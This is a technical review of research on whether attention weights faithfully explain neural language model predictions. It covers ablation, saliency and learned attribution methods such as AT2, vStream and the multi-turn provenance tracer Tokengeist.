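Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the vectors the attention layer receives by importance, regardless of which words shaped those vectors. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some attended to individual words and others to whole sentences.

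Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as a guide. But in the sentence-level recurrent models, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents on each dataset. The researchers were surprised because those models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the class.

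Next, they removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision flipped. If attention ranks items by importance, a few removals should be enough. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which estimate how much the output would change with each weight.

The attention order usually flipped the decision with fewer removals than the random order, but with more than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the documents. In all 16, it took fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often worked slightly better than the gradient alone, so the weights contain some useful information.

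In some of the word-level recurrent models, the researchers had to remove nearly every word before the decision changed. This alone doesn't show that attention ranked the words badly. In the recurrent version of "a dull film", removing "dull" leaves two vectors with scores of 2.8 and 3.1, so the prediction stays the same whatever order the words are removed in. The comparison with gradients is better evidence, because removing words in a gradient-based order changed the decision after fewer removals.

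The encoder again made a large difference. Flips came much sooner in models that mixed each word only with its neighbours, and sooner still in models without an encoder, where attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace's experiments with altered weights. One is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights directly, separately for each text. They therefore didn't show that any trained model would produce the adversarial weights.

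The other argument is that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to one number. Many sets of attention weights will give the same number, so a search unsurprisingly finds some.

They also proposed four tests, which they ran on the six datasets with two classes that were still available:

1. **Uniform weights.** Train the model with equal weights on every word and see if it gets worse.
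2. **Random seeds.** Train the model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway.
3. **Frozen weights in a simpler model.** Give a trained model's attention weights to a model that processes each word separately, and see if they help.
4. **A trained adversary.** Train a whole model to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words.

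Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two of the datasets because replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1). It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so failures on these datasets are weak evidence about attention in general. The table shows F1 scores for the remaining four datasets.

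| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, its own learned attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, the LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, the adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

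With different random seeds, attention stayed fairly similar on SST but varied a lot on Diabetes for patients without the disease, even though nobody was trying to change it. Very different adversarial weights for those patients are therefore weaker evidence against attention as explanation than they seem.

The simpler model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that ordinary attention gives weight to words that are informative about the class. But it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, which a faithful explanation would require. Some of the adversary's poor performance also results from its training, which rewards it for moving attention away from the words the original model weighted heavily.

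The trained adversary minimises

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes its attention further from the original. With moderate values, the average divergence was 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the dataset. F1 scores stayed within 0.01 of the original, and predicted probabilities differed by an average of 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Without any push, the divergence was 0.04 to 0.10. A model that makes nearly the same predictions with quite different attention therefore does exist.

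Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerates how easy attention is to manipulate, but this depends on the dataset. On Diabetes, where uniform weights did the most harm, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.65, but the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690. On IMDB, it reached 0.62, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905. The same adversary's weights gave the simpler model a score of only 0.700. So an LSTM can classify reviews well while attending to positions whose own words predict the answer poorly. Someone reading that model's attention would be misled about which words it used, although this doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

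### Which of the original arguments survive

For many of these classifiers, more than one pattern of attention can produce the same prediction, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversaries help to show. But people who use attention to find important words need the weights to be faithful, not unique, and the altered-weights experiments are weaker evidence about faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumptions that make the two sides' experiments relevant to faithfulness. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. The experiment with a trained adversary relies on the assumption that two models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. This is doubtful, because two calculators can multiply by different methods and always give the same answer. If the adversary does reason differently from the original model, a faithful explanation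 should differ too.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but Neely and colleagues later challenged it. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), they argued that agreement between methods is a good test only if one of the methods is already close to correct, and they found little agreement among many methods. A low correlation therefore can't show which measure is wrong. The difference between models with and without a recurrent encoder is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with the same measures and in Serrano and Smith's removal tests.

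Those removal tests seem to matter most for judging faithfulness, since they measure the effect of each item directly. They show that attention is a noisy guide to which vectors matter, better than chance but worse than an available alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests don't address the removal tests.

The argument that attention is one explanation among several is a sound reply to the objection that it isn't the only one, but it isn't evidence that attention is faithful. Researchers still rely on this argument. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats it to support a model that attends to the sentences of a legal case. The paper also checks how predictions change without the most-attended sentences, which, unlike the argument, could show that those sentences mattered.

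These results also do not settle whether attention is a plausible explanation, which would require human judges. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that if an application only needs a convincing rationale, the existence of other explanations is no objection.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the faithfulness of an explanation method should be judged by degree, for a particular model, task or kind of input. Any explanation simplifies what the model did, so someone can always find a case where it fails. The Diabetes results are consistent with this view, since attention mattered more for patients whom the model identified as diabetic than for the others.

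### Why not use a method built for the question

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that most of these papers want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, usually so that a developer can understand the model. Saliency methods exist for exactly this purpose, and Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to use attention instead. They describe three kinds:

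- **Gradient-based methods** compute how the output responds to small changes in each word's vector.
- **Propagation-based methods** start from the output and divide responsibility for it among the inputs of each layer, back to the words.
- **Occlusion-based methods** remove a word and measure the change in the output.

All three follow the whole path from the words to the prediction, whereas attention weights describe only one point on it.

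The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much the input contributes. In a model that multiplies its input by 2, the gradient is 2 whether the input is 0.1 or 10, but the input contributes 0.2 to the output in the first case and 20 in the second. Multiplying the gradient by the input captures this difference. Another variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over steps between a blank input and the real one, because the gradient can be near zero even for an important word if the model is very confident.

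Bastings and Filippova also reject convenience as a reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

The main reply is that saliency methods have serious problems of their own. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones or training the model on random labels. Either change should greatly alter an explanation of what the model had learned, but only two of the methods fully passed this test. Later work complicated the result by showing that a network's structure can produce sensible-looking maps for some tasks even without useful training.

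Occlusion has a different weakness. Removing a word may leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is odd and not because the word mattered. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge both problems and add that scores for single words can't describe how a model combines words, whichever method produces them.

These problems weaken the case for trusting any single saliency method, but they don't make attention more faithful. Researchers have also trained models to put little attention on words that their predictions still depend on, so a low weight doesn't prove that the model didn't use the word. Bastings and Filippova's argument seems right for the goal they describe, but it doesn't apply to studying what particular attention heads do, which they call a perfectly justified goal.

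### Attention compared with other methods in formulas

Until 2024, the dispute rested mainly on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead derived formulas for several kinds of explanation of the same model. Their model, which is closer to a transformer than an LSTM is, has one layer with $K$ attention heads and classifies a text from the attention of one special token.

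Let $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ be the attention that this token pays to token $t$ in head $i$. Let $s_t^{(i)}$ be the effect of that token's value vector on the final score per unit of attention. The model's score is then

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)} s_t^{(i)}$$

An explanation based on average attention uses the mean of $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ over the heads and leaves out $s_t^{(i)}$. The weights can't be negative, so the explanation can't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

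The gradient with respect to the vector $e_t$ of token $t$ includes both quantities:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(i)}\left[(W_v^{(i)})^{T}(W_\ell^{(i)})^{T} + \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \bar{s}^{(i)}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(W_k^{(i)})^{T}q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the final layer, $q$ is the special token's query, and $\bar{s}$ is the attention-weighted average of $s$. Changing a token alters what the head copies (the left term in the brackets) and how much attention the token receives (the right term). Extra attention raises the score only if the token's effect is above average.

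The attention weight multiplies the bracketed expression, which helps explain why attention and gradients are somewhat correlated. But the value of that expression can be large, small or negative.

The third method, LIME, replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" token and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Each word's coefficient is its importance. For long texts in which every word is different, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient is approximately

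$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\alpha_t^{(i)} s_t^{(i)} - \alpha_{h,t}^{(i)} s_{h,t}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $h$ marks the values for the "unknown" token in the same position. LIME therefore compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute. The printed theorem has an error term that grows with the length of the text, but in the proof it shrinks, so a minus sign is probably missing.

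One example in the paper is a review containing the words "popular" and "questionable". Attention ranked "popular" highest, but the gradient methods and LIME did not. A one-head model with invented numbers shows how the rankings can differ, assuming the "unknown" token contributes nothing.

| Word | Attention | Effect per unit of attention | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
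| questionable | 0.25 | −2.0 | −0.75 |

"Popular" gets more attention, but its value vector barely affects the score, while that of "questionable" pushes the score strongly towards a negative verdict. The correction is similar to the contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, but it compares each value vector with the direction that changes the prediction instead of with the head's output.

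Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention alone. The formulas for this model support that conclusion, because attention leaves out a factor that can change a word's rank or reverse the direction of its effect. However, the formulas don't show that LIME's explanations are correct. LIME removes about half of the distinct words in a text on average, and a model's behaviour on such texts may be a poor guide to how it processes the original.

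The formulas also don't extend directly to deeper models. For one review, the researchers compared LIME with average attention in the first layer of a classifier with six layers and six heads. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's coefficients. They take this to suggest a significant relationship, but a single review is very little evidence.

### What carries over to transformers

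Transformers also have the problem of mixed vectors, because their earlier attention layers combine information from different tokens, as the recurrent encoder did in the 2019 classifiers.

Other studies have also found that different attention can produce the same behaviour, at least in small transformers. Lopardo and colleagues cite a study in which a model could still recognise correctly nested brackets when one layer's attention was almost random. In another, a transformer that learned the topics of texts came close to the best possible result with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensated.

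However, the claim that models hardly need attention does not hold for all models. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that in a classifier that reads one text, attention acts only as a gate on each word's vector, which would explain why changing it had so little effect. This argument doesn't apply to tasks with two texts or to text generation, where the weights also depend on another text or on what the model is currently producing. Bastings and Filippova note that translation models get much worse with uniform weights. Standard transformer language models also depend on attention, even if they can do without many individual heads.

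The experiments are also harder to repeat in a transformer. A classifier with one attention layer has one ranking of words to test, while a transformer has a separate one for every head. Jain and Wallace could change the attention weights without changing any word's vector. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors that all later layers receive, and therefore their attention. Some information also bypasses the change through the residual stream.

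Decision flips are less informative for language models. A model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens may switch to a synonym after a tiny disturbance, which would rarely change the answer of a classifier with five classes. Serrano and Smith warned that flips would be too coarse a measure for such tasks, and that multi-head attention might behave differently from the kind they tested.

Some researchers now combine attention with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps only the positive gradients, much like the combined ranking that did well in Serrano and Smith's tests. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a survey, describes whether attention can serve as explanation as an open question and finds attention patterns harder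 to interpret in deeper layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses about a model, and argues that researchers have to intervene in the model to find which parts produce the output.

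## Causal tests of attention in language models

Unlike in the classifiers of 2019, information in a language model can reach the answer through hundreds of heads, through the tokens in between, and through text the model wrote earlier. To find out which of these routes matter, researchers change part of the model or its input and measure how the output changes, and the conclusions they can draw depend on what they changed.

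### Four ways to intervene

Suppose a user uploads a contract in which one sentence states the notice period, and the model replies that the period is 60 days. Researchers could test the role of that sentence in four ways.

| Intervention | What a changed reply shows | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence | The reply depended on the sentence, by whatever route | The text may read oddly, and later tokens move to new positions |
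| Block attention to it | The reply depended on information that passed through the blocked connections | The blocked weight goes to other tokens |
| Ablate a head | The reply depended on something the head does | Later layers receive unusual vectors, and other heads may compensate |
| Shift attention towards it | The amount of attention in those heads affects the reply | Every other token loses attention |

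Researchers block attention as the causal mask does, by setting the score to minus infinity. A score of zero would still give the token some attention, because $e^0$ is 1.

The effect of blocking also depends on which rows of the matrix researchers change. If they block only the rows of the reply, the notice period can still reach the reply through earlier tokens that attended to the sentence. *CASE* (2026) proves that, in models that reason before they answer, an instruction can still influence the answer through the vectors at the reasoning tokens when attention from the answer to the instruction is blocked. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats blocking a reasoning step as only an approximation to removing it, because the step has already changed the keys and values of later tokens.

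Blocking attention to the sentence in every later row, layer and head also closes those routes. But if the model has already written "60 days" in its reasoning, it can copy the words from there instead of from the contract.

All four interventions can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of an intervention and the model was trained on the altered states. For blocking, that means training on texts with parts hidden, which ordinary language models don't get. Hiding an unrelated passage of the same length gives a rough estimate of how much of an effect comes from the unusual input alone.

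### The case for ablating heads

An attention matrix shows only where a head attends, so researchers use ablation to test whether the head's output matters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour, calls such causal interventions the gold standard, though they take a lot of computation.

The best evidence for the method is that removing certain heads can have selective effects. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a 2025 study in which Basile and colleagues labelled heads by the topics of the words their outputs favoured. Removing the heads labelled "country" made the model worse at geography questions but not at others, whereas general damage would have affected all the questions. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic outputs by 34% to 51%, much more than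 suppressing random heads did.

Researchers can replace a head's output with zero, its average over many texts, or its output on another input. Zero is the crudest choice because later layers may never have received it from that head. An average is more typical but may not match the head's output on any real text. In the contract example, researchers could use the head's output on a copy that says 30 days. If the reply then moves towards "30 days", the head carries information about the length of the notice period.

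Removing one head at a time can miss important heads. Suppose two heads both copy the notice period, and either one is enough for a correct reply. Removing only one has no effect, so each looks unimportant, but removing both makes the reply wrong. Some heads become active only when another head is removed.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account would have to test every combination of components. In a model with 1,024 heads, testing each head separately takes 1,024 runs per input, and testing every combination would take $2^{1024}$. The paper's method instead learns scores that rank components by importance. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, mostly replaces the rest with their values on another input, and adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the original output. The method leads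 a public benchmark for finding causally important parts of models, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. That result is for connections between components, including the feed-forward parts, so it isn't specific to attention heads.

Ablation experiments also need a baseline. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) selects heads whose attention patterns help predict whether the next token will be correct, removes up to 800 of them, and compares the effect with removing the same number of random heads. The test covers 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect predictions. The incorrect ones are useful because arbitrary changes to the model rarely correct a wrong prediction, though they can make a correct one wrong.

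To find out which attended tokens mattered, researchers have to block particular connections within an attention head, as Crosbie and Shutova did with induction heads. Ablating the whole head doesn't show this, even when the ablation is well controlled.

### Adding attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether models work better if they attend more to function words. They counted articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks as function words. They hypothesized that these tokens collect information from nearby text and pass it on.

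The first step was to measure how attention declines with distance, averaged over all heads and layers. In GPT-2, the average weight fell from 0.0184 on the token 5 places back to 0.0019 on the token 50 places back, a drop of about 90%.

Attention seemed to recover at a distance of exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was 3.7 times as high as at a distance of 5. This happened because some of the measurements at that distance landed on the first token of the text, which is an attention sink. If the first token gets half of the attention in a row, only about 8% of the measurements need to land on it to produce this value. Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance from their analysis, but a reader who didn't know about sinks might have concluded from the curve that the model attends to the token exactly 100 positions back.

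To increase attention to function words, they added a bias to the scores before the softmax:

$$A'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_j\right)$$

Here $B_j$ is a constant $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function word and 0 otherwise. The bias is the same in every head and layer, with values of $\delta$ up to 2. Effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
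|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | Not significant, with a largest gain of 0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | Not significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gains of up to 2.82 at short distances and harm of up to 1.53 at longer ones |

In OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya call the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary because the evidence comes from two seeds. Oddly, the largest harm came from a bias of only 0.1, which raises a function word's weight relative to other words by 11%, so chance is a more likely explanation.

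They checked that the bias moved attention. At $\delta = 2$, attention to function words five places back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They didn't check longer distances, where most of their null results lie, and they acknowledge that an attention sink could have absorbed the effect there.

The measured increase is also surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's weight relative to other words by $e^2$, or 7.4. If function words had 20% of the attention in a row, their share should rise to 65%. A rise of 16% to 24% would make sense if they already had about 80%. Or the check may have included other words, since both starting values are close to the average for all tokens at that distance. In that case, the real shift was larger than reported.

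The paper is also not entirely clear about what the bias failed to improve. It describes the outcome as behaviour but reports it as a change in "degradation", and its only formula for degradation measures how attention declines with distance.

### Do function words matter in other ways?

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it, and that function words matter because of the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive. They base this partly on three other experiments.

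One experiment replaced function words with line breaks and measured the probability of a later word. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered that probability more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. In GPT-2, the two replacements had about the same effect. Line breaks carry meaning of their own, so they aren't a neutral substitute. Average effects also differed by up to a factor of two between runs of the experiment.

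The paper also tests commas inserted where a clause might end. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas changed the target word's probability by −0.007, compared with −0.029 for random content words. The paper's discussion of GPT-2 treats these negative values as damage, so the commas did less harm than the random words but didn't clearly help. The random words also went into random positions, which may explain part of the difference. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, at a distance of 50 tokens, commas moved the target word up 3,294 places in the model's ranking, compared with 280 for the control.

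The last experiment gave models four similar facts about people with invented names and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. OPT-1.3B's better recall is what one would expect if attention mattered, because its attention declines more slowly with distance. Dangal and Shakya say the models' attention would lead one to expect the opposite result. Better evidence for their view is that both models improved with distance while their attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

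Their conclusion about vectors is plausible but goes further than the experiments support. Information in a function word's vector can reach another position only through attention, so if that information matters, some attention to the word must matter too. The results are more consistent with the narrower claim that these models didn't need more attention to function words in every head. All were base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, given inputs of up to 512 tokens, so larger chat models may behave differently.

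### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) examines whether unmodified attention weights can predict the effect of hiding part of the input. Its method, AT2, uses each head's attention as a separate feature and learns how much to rely on it.

Let $a_{lh}(s)$ be the attention mass that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on a source $s$, such as a word or sentence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The importance of the source is

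$$\tau_s = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned weight for the head. If all these weights are equal, the formula gives a plain average. Training starts from there and works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts, let the model answer them, and record every head's attention.
2. For each example, make 32 versions of the input in which each token has a 50% chance of being hidden. Hidden tokens are blocked in all heads and layers.
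3. Measure the probability of the original answer sentence in each version.
4. Predict the same result by adding up the importance scores of the tokens that remain visible.
5. Adjust the head weights to make the predictions correlate as well as possible with the measured probabilities, after converting those to log-odds.

This takes 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. AT2 can then explain a new answer by applying the formula to the attention weights, with no further ablations.

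This can work better than averaging. Suppose, for example, that training gives head A a weight of 0.9 and head B a weight of 0.1.

| Source | Head A | Head B | Plain average | Learned score | Fall in log-probability when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| Sentence with the answer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.545 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.2 |

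The plain average ranks the opening sentence first because head B attends to it strongly, even though head B's attention is only weakly related to the answer. The learned weights rank the sources correctly.

Real heads differ in a similar way. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text. A learned weight can also partly correct for the length of value vectors, which the attention matrix leaves out. If a head usually attends to tokens with short value vectors, even its heavy attention will tend to go with small effects, and training can reduce its weight. But AT2 has only one weight per head, so it can't reduce the contribution of a sink without also reducing that of useful tokens in the same head.

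### How well the predictions hold up

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their first measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability after hiding the five highest-scoring sources. Their second, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), was the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results of hiding random sets of sources.

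AT2 consistently beat both plain averaging and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to each answer, which needs at least 32 new runs per answer to reach similar quality. AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. Its advantage over plain averaging was large for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. AT2 did about equally well whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general collection.

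The researchers then used the scores to remove less important passages before the model answered questions. This improved answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by fitting a model to each answer with 32 runs. The check is useful because answer quality doesn't depend on the definition of importance used in training.

The other tests somewhat favour AT2, because its training and the LDS both use inputs with about half of the sources hidden. Such inputs are unusual, and hiding one sentence in an otherwise complete document may have a different effect. As with the injection and hallucination detectors, predicting an effect doesn't show that it passed through the heads with the largest weights.

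*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also improves on raw attention by considering its effect on the output. It counts only paths that end at the predicted token and takes value vectors into account. Replacing this part with ordinary attention rollout reduced HETA's agreement with measured causal effects.

### The same method for images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to models that reason about images. Its method, vStream, groups image tokens into regions such as objects or blocks of text, then learns one weight per head to predict the effect of hiding regions. As with AT2, training used 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each. Training took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

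The table shows the range of average results across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. InputGrad and AttnLRP work backwards from the output through the network, and TAM uses the model's internal activations.

| Method | LDS | Fall in log-probability after hiding the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
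| InputGrad | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| TAM | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
| vStream | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Random scores reach an LDS of about 0.3, so a plain average of attention is only slightly better than chance. With learned head weights, the same attention data works about as well as methods that take roughly 100 times as long.

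The learned weights transferred less well between tasks than AT2's. With Qwen3-VL, weights trained and tested on the same kind of task had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74, but only 0.53 to 0.65 on other kinds. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the problem. The predictions also became less accurate about a fifth of the way through reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Kang, Han and colleagues suggest that this drop in accuracy could serve as an early warning. But they trained the weights only on examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy may have dropped only because the reasoning was unlike the training examples.

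### Tracing an answer back through earlier turns

AT2 scores the text that an answer uses directly. In a long conversation, that text may be the model's own summary of something a user or tool provided much earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on the assistant's own decision in turn 24, which combined the customer's health reason from turn 23 with a booking record that a tool returned in turn 9. The assistant could look up the record because the customer had given a user ID in turn 3.

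Attribution from the final answer alone gave the highest score to turn 27, a tool result that confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance. Tang and colleagues call this kind of failure provenance collapse, in which the original source gets little attention at the end because the model has already worked its content into a later message.

Role totals can also mislead because they count only direct attention. Suppose an answer gives 70% of its attention to an earlier assistant message, 20% to the user and 10% to a tool result. If the assistant message drew 90% of its content from the tool result, the tool accounts for 10% directly and another 63% through the message. The role totals make the answer look as if it rests mostly on the model's own text, when most of the information came from the tool.

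Tokengeist doesn't calculate such shares. It builds a map of which turns depend on which:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, using average attention, AT2 or another method.
2. Give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and keep the top three turns.
3. Stop at turns from the user or the system prompt.
4. From a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool.
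5. From an assistant turn, repeat the process with the whole turn as the text to explain, up to eight steps back.
6. Drop links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

### How the researchers tested Tokengeist

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations involving tools, taken from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. Each claim has a reference map of its sources. Source recall is the percentage of original sources that a method finds. Link accuracy is an F1 score, which penalises both missing and false links.

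| Model and scoring method | Tracing | ConFETTI, link accuracy | ConFETTI, source recall | TauBench, link accuracy | TauBench, source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average attention | One step | 39.5 | 34.6 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average attention | Repeated | 72.1 | 92.6 | 52.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 | One step | 39.6 | 38.1 | 17.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 | Repeated | 71.2 | 92.7 | 40.3 | 88.0 |
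| Qwen2.5-7B, average attention | One step | 39.5 | 34.6 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average attention | Repeated | 73.0 | 94.1 | 55.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AT2 | One step | 40.7 | 44.8 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AT2 | Repeated | 73.4 | 93.0 | 62.8 | 89.3 |
| No model, similarity of meaning | One step | 26.7 | 58.5 | 10.3 | 39.8 |
| No model, similarity of meaning | Repeated | 37.4 | 80.7 | 14.7 | 76.5 |

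Repeated tracing found far more of the sources than one-step attribution did, with every scoring method. Some of the gap exists because the one-step methods keep at most three turns, while the average chain in TauBench is nearly seven steps long. One-step attribution performed well on claims that depended directly on a source.

The automatic link from a tool result to its tool call explains little of the gain in source recall. In TauBench, adding that link to one-step attribution raised recall by at most 4 points, while repeated tracing raised it by 33 to 71 points. The gain also does not depend on attention, since tracing by similarity of meaning, which uses no attention weights, found 76.5% of the sources in TauBench. However, attention was much better at identifying the intermediate links.

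The benchmark isn't a causal test. Language models produced the reference maps, and people reviewed only a small sample. GPT-4.1 generated the original TauBench conversations, so the attention weights came from a different model than the one that wrote the replies. To address this, the researchers had Llama and Qwen rewrite the assistant's turns and then trace their own text. Repeated tracing still performed clearly better, and Llama's source recall on TauBench rose from 31.3% to 89.3%. But the reference maps only record where the information could reasonably have come from. To test whether the customer's health reason led to the refund claim, researchers would have to change the reason, let the model rewrite every later turn, and see whether the claim changed.

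### Which heads, which tokens and what they carry

Dangal and Shakya tested something different from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be correct. A model can depend on a sentence without benefiting from more attention to it. If the model is 95% sure of an answer and hiding the source lowers this to 20%, the model depends on the source, but doubling the attention to it can raise the model's confidence by at most 5 percentage points.

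The experiments also differ in how they treat heads. The bias towards function words affected every head equally, including heads that may have had no use for those words, while AT2 gives little weight to heads whose attention doesn't predict the effect of hiding text. AT2 succeeds with the same attention data that a plain average uses poorly, which suggests that many null results for average attention are weak evidence about individual heads.

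The choice of tokens also matters. Dangal and Shakya chose tokens by grammatical category, whether or not they held anything the model needed at that point. Split-softmax and user-token steering, which did improve some behaviours, moved attention towards instructions or towards text that contained the answer. A token can also carry information from other tokens. In the airline conversation, attention to turn 24 mattered because that turn held conclusions drawn from the customer and the booking record.

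Learned head weights are not better for every purpose, though. With repeated tracing on TauBench, replacing average attention with AT2 raised Qwen's link accuracy from 55.0 to 62.8 but lowered Llama's from 52.5 to 40.3. AT2 is trained to predict the effect of hiding text, which isn't quite the same as finding where information came from.

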